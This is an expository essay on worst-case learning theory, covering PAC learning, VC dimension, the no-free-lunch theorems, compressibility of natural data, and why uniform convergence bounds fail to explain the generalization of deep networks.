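# Worst-case learning theory and the structure of natural data

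## What a distribution-free guarantee promises

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central question is when a rule that fits a sample will also hold for cases outside it. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the field's foundations around 1970, and in 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant reformulated the subject in terms of efficient algorithms. The field's best-known theorems hold for any process that generates the data, as long as that process does not change. Because they apply to photographs and sentences in the same way as to random noise, they do not describe what makes a photograph or a sentence learnable.

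Deep neural networks are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure tunes to fit data. Since the early 2010s, they have learned from images and text far better than these theorems can explain. Some researchers conclude that the classical theory was misleading because it allowed for kinds of data that do not occur in the world. A related dispute concerns agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents aimed at making advanced AI safe, where theorists also often reason about the worst case. Both disputes depend on what the classical guarantees cover.

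### The learning problem

Suppose a program must learn which men are of "medium build" from their height and weight. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses this example. Each man is a point in a plane. Points are drawn from an unknown probability distribution D, and a target function f gives each point its correct label, yes or no. The learner receives m examples, each an independent draw from D together with its label. It then picks a hypothesis h, its guess at f, from a fixed set of candidates called the hypothesis class H, such as the set of all upright rectangles in the plane. The training error of h is the share of the m examples that h labels wrongly, and its true error is the probability that h mislabels a fresh draw from D. The learner can compute the training error but not the true error. The difference between the two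 is the generalization gap.

Valiant's criterion of success has two tolerances, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, motivates as follows. An error parameter ε allows for rare cases that never turn up in the sample. A confidence parameter δ allows for a sample that is unrepresentative through bad luck. A successful learner is therefore "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Leaving aside limits on running time, a class of target functions is PAC learnable if

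- there exist an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that,
- for every distribution D over the inputs, every target function f in the class, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- the algorithm, on receiving m(ε, δ) examples, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε.

In the definition, the algorithm and the sample size come before the distribution, so one number of examples has to suffice for every D. If the distribution came first, a designer could build the algorithm around it, and the resulting property would be weaker. Blumer and colleagues define that weaker property separately, as learnability under a particular distribution P.

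Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved a slightly different guarantee thirteen years before Valiant, in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. For suitable classes, there is a sample size, again independent of D, that is large enough for every distribution to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all hypotheses in the class simultaneously have a training error within ε of their true error. This property, called uniform convergence, justifies choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error, because no hypothesis in the class can then have a true error more than ε above its training error.

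The rectangle example shows how a guarantee can hold for every distribution. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between them. We can mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4 under D. If at least one example lands in each strip, the margin has probability below ε. The chance that m examples all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, and from this Blumer and colleagues conclude that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough. With ε = δ = 0.05 that is about 350. The distribution determines how wide the strips are but doesn't affect the number of examples needed, because the learner would probably have seen an example from any region where it would often err.

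This reasoning works only because the same D supplies both the training examples and the later test. A distribution-free guarantee still requires that the draws be independent, that the distribution stay fixed and, in Valiant's version, that the target belong to a known class. Servedio illustrates the need for a fixed distribution with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, and whose knowledge may be useless in a rain forest.

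### Counting hypotheses

When H is finite, a short argument gives an explicit sample size. Take one bad hypothesis, with true error above ε. The probability that it nevertheless labels all m examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ as soon as

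m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Any algorithm that finds a hypothesis consistent with that many examples is then PAC. For a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses, roughly a million, ln|H| is 13.9. With ε = δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and the bound is 16.9/0.05, or about 340 examples. The bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 14 examples to it. A learner can search a million hypotheses with a few hundred examples and have a guarantee, whatever distribution the data come from.

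The argument presupposes that some hypothesis in H fits the target perfectly. Without that assumption one has to estimate the error of every hypothesis, not merely rule out lucky survivors, and the price goes up. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the standard result by applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expectation, to each hypothesis in turn and adding up the chances of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalization gap of every h in H is at most

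√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

A neural network with one million parameters is small by current standards. If each parameter is stored in 32 bits, the parameters occupy 32 million bits, so the class contains at most 2^32,000,000 different networks and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. The term in δ is negligible beside it. With 50,000 training images, 2m is 100,000, and the bound on the gap is about √222, or 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. The network would need more than 11 million images to bring the bound below 1, and about 4.4 billion to bring it down to 0.05.

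### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting hypotheses fails when H is infinite, as the set of all rectangles is. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different labelings that the hypotheses can produce on a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

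Blumer and colleagues illustrate the idea with intervals on a line, where an interval labels the points inside it "yes" and all others "no". Given two points, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each point some interval contains only that one. All four labelings are possible, so intervals shatter two points. They cannot shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals.

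Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, the number of available labelings stops doubling with each new point and grows only as a power of the sample size. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, for any distribution D and any sample size m of at least 2/ε², the probability that at least one hypothesis has a gap above ε is at most 4G(2m)e^(−ε²m/8), where G(2m) is the largest number of labelings the class can produce on any 2m points. When G grows only as a power of m, the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than G grows, so the bound approaches zero.

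Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable for all distributions if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The "only if" half depends on a matching lower bound, a relative of the no-free-lunch theorems. A class can have few parameters and still have infinite VC dimension. Zhao gives the example of the rule that labels x by the sign of sin(ax), whose only parameter is a. Its VC dimension is infinite because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably placed points.

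For deep networks, counting labelings instead of hypotheses improves the guarantee little. Zhao shows that a network with p parameters whose units output only a sign has a VC dimension at most on the order of p log p. The resulting guarantee is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. His proof uses a product to count all the labelings the architecture could produce, and he notes that it does not consider which are likely on natural data or which training would reach.

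### Four meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" can refer to four different things in this setting, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Valiant's definition requires the sample size to suffice for the worst-case distribution D and the worst-case target function in the class. One can treat these as a single choice, since a distribution over labelled examples fixes both.

Uniform convergence adds a worst case over hypotheses. The learner's choice of h depends on the sample, so the errors of h on that sample are not a fair test of it. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to bound the gap of the chosen h by the largest gap of any function in the class. One can take this maximum with D fixed and fully known, so an analysis can use a worst case over hypotheses without using one over data distributions.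 The figure of 15 involves both worst cases, and the calculation doesn't show how much each contributes.

In a third use, the phrase describes guarantees about arbitrary sequences of data, with no distribution involved. Kearns, Li and colleagues note in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* that when examples arrive in an endless stream, the next one may contradict the current hypothesis. E. Mark Gold's earlier model of language learning dealt with this problem by requiring only that the learner eventually settle on a correct rule. Later work on arbitrary sequences usually measures regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best member, in hindsight, of a fixed comparison set.

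Finally, "worst case" may refer to the worst single input. The PAC guarantee is not pessimistic in this sense, because it limits only the average error under D and permits any mistake that is rare enough. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise lions from a sample with no unusually small ones. The learned rule may include the condition "is large" and so reject every small lion. If small lions are rare under D, the rule still counts as approximately correct. But someone choosing the inputs could make it fail every time by presenting only small lions. Zhao accordingly lists adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs crafted to cause errors, among the things that uniform convergence does not address.

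### Why theorists left the distribution open

Theorists had practical reasons for wanting guarantees that hold under any distribution. Statistical pattern recognition already had methods that worked under particular assumed distributions, but Kearns and colleagues objected that these distributions were "not necessarily representative of nature". Valiant's model avoids this problem by assuming only that some fixed distribution exists. Servedio gives a similar reason, that in general one may know little about the settings in which a learner will have to perform.

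A more technical advantage is that a learner with a distribution-free guarantee can be used inside algorithms that change the distribution of the examples. For instance, a learner for simple rules can learn richer ones if it first replaces each example's attributes with combinations of them. The combinations follow a very different distribution from the original attributes, but as Servedio notes, this does no harm because the guarantee holds for that distribution too. Boosting, a technique that reruns a mediocre learner on reweighted examples to build an accurate one, also needs a learner that can handle distributions other than the original. The general result behind boosting does not apply to learners whose guarantee covers only the uniform distribution.

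Yet the founders of the theory also had a measure of capacity that does depend on the data. The VC entropy of a class is the logarithm of the number of labelings the class can produce on m points drawn from D, averaged over draws. The second half of the 1971 paper proves that, for any given D, uniform convergence holds if and only if the entropy divided by m tends to zero. The entropy can stay bounded even when the VC dimension is infinite. For example, the class of all finite unions of intervals on a line shatters sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. But if D places all its probability on ten points, the class can produce at most 2¹⁰ labelings, however large the sample. The entropy therefore never exceeds ten bits, and uniform convergence holds for this D even though no distribution-free guarantee exists for the class.

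Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, organizes the theory around three conditions. The first two apply to a given distribution. One, on the VC entropy, determines whether training error converges to true error, and a stricter one, on the annealed VC entropy, ensures that it converges fast. The third uses the growth function, the logarithm of the maximum number of labelings over all possible samples, and covers every distribution at once. Vapnik explains that he adopted the third because he wanted a machine "for solving many different problems". The distribution-free form was therefore a choice, though a well-motivated one, since nobody can compute the VC entropy without knowing the distribution. Researchers who did compute such quantities tended to assume a convenient distribution. Opper (1998), in *On the Annealed VC Entropy for Margin Classifiers*, computed the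 annealed entropy of separating planes for inputs with a spherical Gaussian distribution, whose samples resemble noise rather than photographs.

Vapnik did not regard the maximum over hypotheses as optional in the same way. A learning method is consistent if, with enough data, its error approaches the best that the class allows. He shows that a method that simply minimises training error is consistent only if the worst function in the class converges. He concludes that any theory of such methods must be a "worst case analysis", and this holds even when the distribution is fixed. The theorem does not extend to a learner that favours some well-fitting hypotheses over others.

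### The charge against the theory

By the 2010s the gap between guarantee and practice had become hard to ignore. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that if the VC results for neural networks are roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should be useful on data outside its training set, yet networks with tens of millions were in that decade solving problems on which other methods had made little progress. Blaming this failure on the guarantees being distribution-free requires an argument with four premises.

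1. The guarantee covers hostile distributions, under which the examples already seen give little help with the rest. This follows from the words "for every distribution".
2. Covering hostile distributions makes the guarantee pessimistic about all the others. This is less obvious than it sounds, because the maximum over hypotheses could produce a vacuous bound even if D were known.
3. Natural data are not hostile. Images and text have regularities that make them much easier to learn from than the worst case. This is an empirical claim, and measurements can test it.
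4. The theory therefore misjudged deep networks. This premise needs the absence of a guarantee to count as a prediction of failure. Kawaguchi and colleagues deny that it does: the upper bounds establish that low capacity implies a small gap, not that high capacity implies a large one, and the lower bounds establish only that some bad distribution exists, which need not resemble the data at hand.

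## No-free-lunch theorems and the need for assumptions

Critics of classical learning theory start from the premise that a distribution-free guarantee must cover even unfavorable distributions. Two theorems, both called "no free lunch" and often confused, make that premise precise. The first, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, concerns a learner's error averaged over every possible target function. The second, a standard result included in a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, shows that for each learner there is a distribution on which it does badly.

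### Wolpert's average over all targets

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates Wolpert's theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is labeled tasty or not tasty. Suppose a learner is given the labels for six kinds and has to predict the other two. Four labelings of those two kinds remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both under one labeling, right about only one under two labelings, and wrong about both under the fourth. If the four labelings have equal weight, its average error is 1/2.

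If the target function is drawn uniformly from all possible functions, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on the inputs it has not seen, whatever its training sample. Averaged over all these functions, cross-validation, which picks the method that best predicts held-out examples, does no better on unseen inputs than a rule that picks the method that predicts them worst.

Weighting all functions equally amounts to labelling each input by a coin flip. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a sequence of one million 1s, after which the next element is still as likely to be 0 as 1 under the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that there is no reason to adopt this distribution, and that doing so is the same as assuming that learning is impossible.

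Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that he uses the uniform average to compare learners and never claimed that the world is uniform. If method A beats method B on some targets, B must beat A by a corresponding amount on the others. He adds that merely saying the real distribution over targets is non-uniform does not help, because the learners tie again when averaged over all such distributions. To prefer one learner, a person has to say which non-uniform distribution holds. This seems right, and it is compatible with the objection. Both sides accept that a learner can beat guessing only if it has an inductive bias that suits the targets it meets.

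### One bad distribution for each learner

The learning-theory version of the no-free-lunch theorem bounds a learner's error on a worst-case target instead of averaging over all problems. Let H be a hypothesis class that shatters some set of 2m points, and let D be the uniform distribution on that set. Then for every learner that receives m examples drawn from D, there is a target function in H on which the learner's expected error under D is at least 1/4.

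To prove the theorem, we label the 2m points by independent fair coin flips. Because H shatters the set, every possible labeling matches some hypothesis in H. The sample contains at most m distinct points, so at least m points are missing from it. The sample carries no information about the missing points' labels, so the learner mislabels each of them with probability 1/2. A fresh draw from D lands on a missing point with probability at least 1/2. Averaged over the coin flips and the samples, the error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For at least one labeling, the error averaged over the samples alone must also be at least 1/4, and that labeling is the target in the theorem.

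An expected error of 1/4 implies that the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, since otherwise the average would be lower. So m examples cannot satisfy Valiant's criterion for an ε below 1/8 and a δ below 1/7. If the VC dimension of H is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, and no number of examples is enough. This is the "only if" half of the equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the textbook uses the theorem to prove it.

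Wolpert also uses coin flips, but here they serve only to find one bad target. Another learner, such as one that always outputs that target, makes no errors on it. The figure is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the theorem counts errors over the whole distribution, including points the learner has already seen, whereas Wolpert counts only errors on unseen points. The theorem also depends on the class H. If H has VC dimension 10, the theorem covers samples of at most five examples.

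For a network that can label 100,000 points in every possible way, the theorem guarantees that there is a distribution on which the expected error after training on 50,000 examples is at least 1/4. That distribution need not resemble photographs. As Goldblum and colleagues observe, such failures would not matter if they never occurred in practice.

### Nineteen inputs and nineteen outputs

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the possible functions can be counted. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its output for 0.

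The function can take any of 19 values at each of the other 16 inputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Fixing the value at 0 leaves 15 inputs free, so exactly 19¹⁵ of the consistent functions, about 15 quintillion, give each possible value at 0, and a vote among them would tie all 19 values.

Most people would still guess f(x) = x, and so predict 0. A rival is

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

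where we keep only the remainder after division by 19. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits all three observations, but it predicts 9 at 0. One might dismiss it because it is a cubic. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this setting and only 19² = 361 of degree one or less, and guarantees are better for small classes. Yet the rival also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The finite-class bound depends on a class only through its size, so it treats the two classes identically and does not indicate which of them contains a function that fits the truth.

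The VC dimension also does not distinguish sensible rules from bizarre ones. Suppose we start with any class of yes-or-no rules and any fixed rule g, and reverse the answer of every rule in the class wherever g answers yes. This only permutes the labelings of any set of points, so the new class shatters exactly the same sets as the old one. The reversal can therefore turn a class of sensible rules into a class of bizarre ones without changing its VC dimension. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no binary classifier is inherently simple, because only the flexibility of the class matters. A preference for low-degree polynomials does not work in general either. It fails badly on the function that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest, which most people would also find simple.

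### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience alone cannot justify choosing f(x) = x, even though simple formulas have often turned out to be right. Suppose a learner faces a series of N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs, and has finished m of them, learning each of those functions in full. There are kⁿ possible functions. If we number them, the whole series becomes a single function from positions in the series to these numbers, and the earlier count applies to it. Of the series that agree with the m finished problems, exactly k^((N−m−1)n) continue with each of the kⁿ candidates for the next problem. This holds even if the first thousand problems all had the answer f(x) = x.

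The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days, all survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 is right about a new input on the fourth day, the same rate as guessing. Selection produces creatures that generalize only if the initial population already contained more of some functions than of others.

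Under the theorem, people can still learn from experience which biases work if they assume that later problems will resemble earlier ones, and engineers routinely do this. But data cannot justify that assumption without circular reasoning, as David Hume argued about induction in the eighteenth century.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and still find a role for learning theory. In their view, many standard algorithms take as inputs both the data and a model or hypothesis class that the user chooses, and the choice of class carries the bias. The theory can then show that an algorithm does nearly as well as the chosen class permits, which gives a reason to minimise training error rather than maximise it. This justification is relative to the class, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that no class has an absolute justification, one that would hold in every learning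 situation.

### Compressible data and simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues ask which assumption real data appear to satisfy, leaving aside the problem of justification. They propose low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all strings are close to incompressible. At most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a dataset that compresses well is very unlike a uniform draw.

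They used the standard tool bzip2 to compress a collection of Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, and included the decompression program in the sizes. The reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes and the speech to 8.36 gigabytes. After random shuffling, the same data compressed to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The original order therefore reduced the compressed size by about half for the text and about a seventh for the audio. A later section discusses the regularities behind these savings.

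These figures concern inputs, but the no-free-lunch theorems are about labels, so Goldblum and colleagues tested labels by using trained networks as compressors. If a classifier gives high probability to the correct labels, they can be stored in fewer bits, because likely labels can have short codes. Even with the classifier's description counted in the total, networks compressed the labels of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of most of the tables tested, to well below the size that random labels would need. Goldblum and colleagues also prove that on a large enough dataset with random labels, no classifier with a short description can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the data it was fitted to.

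They also tested whether a bias built for one kind of data helps with another. They packed the columns of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into the pixels of artificial images, and trained a small network designed for photographs on the result. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, yet the network predicted well. A bound based on description length explained most of its performance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of a hypothesis h exceeds its training error by at most

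√((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and K(h) is the length in bits of a self-delimiting program for h. The formula resembles the finite-class bound, with the description length of the one chosen hypothesis in place of the logarithm of the class size. It holds for every distribution, but it gives a useful figure only where a compressible hypothesis fits the data.

The evidence that networks prefer simple functions is more mixed. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression that produces the sequence, and the larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. But GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text,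 so this preference may come from the data and not the architecture.

To see how much of the preference for simplicity comes from training, Goldblum and colleagues sampled 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from versions of GPT-2 before and after training. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence by repetition. Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36, untrained networks 98.00 or just under, and trained networks between 46.34 and 60.81. With so many samples, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is clearly statistically significant, but it is less than half a percent, and almost all of the preference in this test appeared with training. Untrained networks did produce the most repetitive sequences of length ten far more often than chance would, but repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues describe several of the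 experiments as proofs of concept, and concede that no mathematical proof can establish what real datasets are like.

They also challenge, in practice, the belief that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. They combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT-B/16, and penalised reliance on the large one. GoogLeNet alone scored 93.84% on CIFAR-10 and 69.78% on the much larger ImageNet, while ViT-B/16 scored 72.02% and 81.07%. The combination scored 93.86% and 81.09%, matching the better network on both. On CIFAR-100 it scored about three points lower than GoogLeNet.

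Later work has tried to explain the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and co-authors that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks could also compute take up a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find such a function. A 2026 paper by Arthur Jacot relates a measure of parameter size in one family of networks to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, though it is unclear whether practical training minimises that measure. These results suggest why counting functions equally can mislead when a learner reaches some much more easily than others, an issue that also arises in arguments about which goals training would give an AI system. Neither result establishes a preference for all short programs.

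### Favouring short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why anyone should expect low complexity in the next problem. Past datasets cannot justify that expectation, because of the theorem on past problems. The researchers' answer starts from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence by averaging the predictions of all possible programs. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which rises or falls as the data arrive.

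The average in this scheme assigns any data at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that a program of length ℓ assigns them. If loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happens, the average's total loss is therefore at most ℓ bits greater than the program's, however long the sequence. This bound on regret holds in the worst case over data sequences, with no assumption about a distribution. However, no computer can carry out the method exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop producing output.

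In most programming languages, f(x) = x has a shorter program than the cubic, so Solomonoff induction would favour it. But someone could design a language in which the cubic is a one-character command. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. This is negligible over a long sequence, but after three observations it can determine which function is favoured. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe any set of prior probabilities as a preference for simplicity in some language, which leaves the word "simplicity" with little meaning. They name Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg as critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for inductive reasoning, a view Hutter had defended in earlier work.

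Their 2026 reply replaces simplicity with accessibility. They give the universal computer access to a store q of all the information the learner already has, which might include the contents of the World Wide Web. Programs are now short if they are short given q. If a better language is available to the learner, its interpreter is in the store, and a program needs only a brief pointer to it. They then prove that, for any rival predictor p and any data x,

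loss of the universal predictor − loss of p ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant,

where I(p : x | q) is the information that the code of p contains about x beyond what q provides. A rival can win by a wide margin only if someone has built knowledge of the answers into it, and a companion theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create such knowledge from nothing. In the example with 19 inputs, a simple program could settle on f(x) = x after one observation. Nobody could have singled out the cubic before seeing all three, because its formula contains them.

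This reply largely meets the objection about language, at least for a learner whose store is rich. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The theorem covers only the logarithmic loss, which rewards hedging. If the learner must commit to a definite prediction for each bit, an adversary can construct a sequence on which the universal predictor is always wrong, while one of two simple rules, always answering 0 or always answering 1, is right at least half the time. They regard such a sequence as unnatural, which is again an assumption about data. Even for the logarithmic loss, the guarantee is only comparative. On coin-flip labels, all accessible predictors fail, and the universal predictor does about as well as any of them.

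Distribution-free guarantees therefore do cover hostile distributions. The theorems also establish that a learner which succeeds on photographs or sentences depends on some assumption that hostile distributions violate, but they do not identify that assumption. The same counting argument applies to the straight line and the cubic. A preference for accessible programs gives a learner a way to choose between hypotheses, but does not show that the choice will be correct. Measurement is needed to determine whether natural data are easier than the worst case, and in what respect.

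## Random labels, vacuous bounds and which worst case failed

Uniform convergence takes a worst case over hypotheses as well as over data distributions. So even if natural data are easier than the worst case, the worst case over distributions may not be what makes the guarantees for neural networks vacuous. An experiment from 2016 and a theorem from 2019 help to separate the two possible causes.

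### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on data from which they had removed the pattern to be learned. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The four networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, so each had at least 24 parameters per training image. Two were small versions of the image networks Inception and AlexNet, and the others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one or three hidden layers of 512 units.

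The researchers altered the data in several ways:

- Random labels: every image receives a class chosen at random.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image receives a random class with some probability p, and otherwise keeps its own.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images.
- Random pixels: each image has its own rearrangement.
- Gaussian noise: random pixels with the same mean and variance as the original data replace the images.

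The researchers kept the training method and its settings the same. The method was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. In every case training loss fell to nearly zero. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* reports that training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. The network began to fit noise images sooner than randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

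The following accuracies, in percent, are for CIFAR-10 without explicit regularization, meaning added techniques that discourage overfitting.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
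| MLP, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels, even without settings tuned for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what random guessing would score. With the true labels and no regularization, the same architecture scored 59.80% on the test images.

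When only some CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. It therefore memorized the wrong labels while still using the pattern in the right ones. Explicit regularization improved test accuracy but did not account for most of it. With two such techniques, the ImageNet network still memorized about 91% of the random labels. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels under weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

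Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network they tested.

### What a bound must take from the data

The small Inception network had a generalization gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The two runs used the same architecture, training algorithm, images and sample size, and differed only in the labels. A bound that holds for every distribution and depends only on what the runs share must have the same value for both. That value must be at least about 90 points to cover the random labels, so no proof can give a smaller bound of this kind for the true labels.

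This argument covers bounds based on the VC dimension. It also covers Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the best hypothesis in a class can match coin-flip labels on the actual inputs:

Rademacher complexity = average over random signs σ of the maximum over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

If the class can fit every labeling of the sample, this quantity is 1, its largest possible value. It depends on the images but not on their labels, so even a bound that uses the real images can be vacuous. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss, has the same weakness. It is a property of the algorithm alone, so it has to hold whatever the labels are.

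The experiment is consistent with the theorems, since the networks trained on random labels did have an enormous generalization gap. A bound that uses one number for all distributions is vacuous here, even if it covers only the network that training returns and takes no maximum over a class. This supports the second premise of the criticism of classical theory, that covering hostile distributions makes a guarantee pessimistic about the rest, but it doesn't show that the worst case over hypotheses is at fault.

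### Norms and margins

One response was to let the bound depend on the trained network. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published such a bound in 2017, and Behnam Neyshabur and co-authors published a similar one in 2018. Leaving out constants and some dependence on the size of the network, both have roughly the form

gap ≲ (input size × product of spectral norms × distance from initialization) / (margin × √m).

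The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The distance from initialization is how far training has moved the weights. The margin is the amount by which the network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other. All these quantities depend on the labels used in training, so the bound can be lower for true labels than for random ones. A network with millions of parameters also counts as simple under this bound if its output changes slowly with its input and its margins are wide.

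Zhang and colleagues had already found that a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. When they preprocessed MNIST images of handwritten digits, the norm of a linear classifier's weights rose from about 220 to 390, but its test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how the newer bounds change with the sample size m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after each example and stopping when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew in proportion to m^0.68. With ten times as many examples, test error would fall by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rise by a factor of about 4.8. The bounds grew because, with more data, the weights moved farther from their starting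 point and the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as m. Older bounds based on counting parameters do shrink as the sample grows.

The newer bounds grew with more data only when batches were small. With 32 examples per update, they fell as m^(−0.23), but test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44), so the bounds described the effect of more data badly in both settings.

### Failure on a benign distribution

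Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in some cases no choice of norm would help, though a poor choice might still explain these results. Their simplest example is a linear classifier.

A few coordinates of each input carry a signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with variance 32/D each, and D is much larger than m. The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each of the m training examples. This gives weights of 2mu on the signal coordinates. On the noise coordinates, the weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

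The classifier is right about an example when the label times the output is positive. Three cases matter:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 2mu · 2u = 4. The new noise is nearly perpendicular to the stored noise and contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training example, the stored noise includes that example's own noise, which contributes its squared length, about 32. The total is about 36.
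- On a training example with its noise reversed, the contribution is about −32. The total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

A classifier trained on a sample S therefore mislabels every example in S′, a copy of S with all the noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S and S′ are equally probable. Uniform convergence has to hold on a collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is at most 1/4, any such collection contains some S together with its S′. The classifier learned from S has an error of 1 on S′, while its true error is at most a tiny ε. Any uniform convergence bound is therefore at least 1 − ε.

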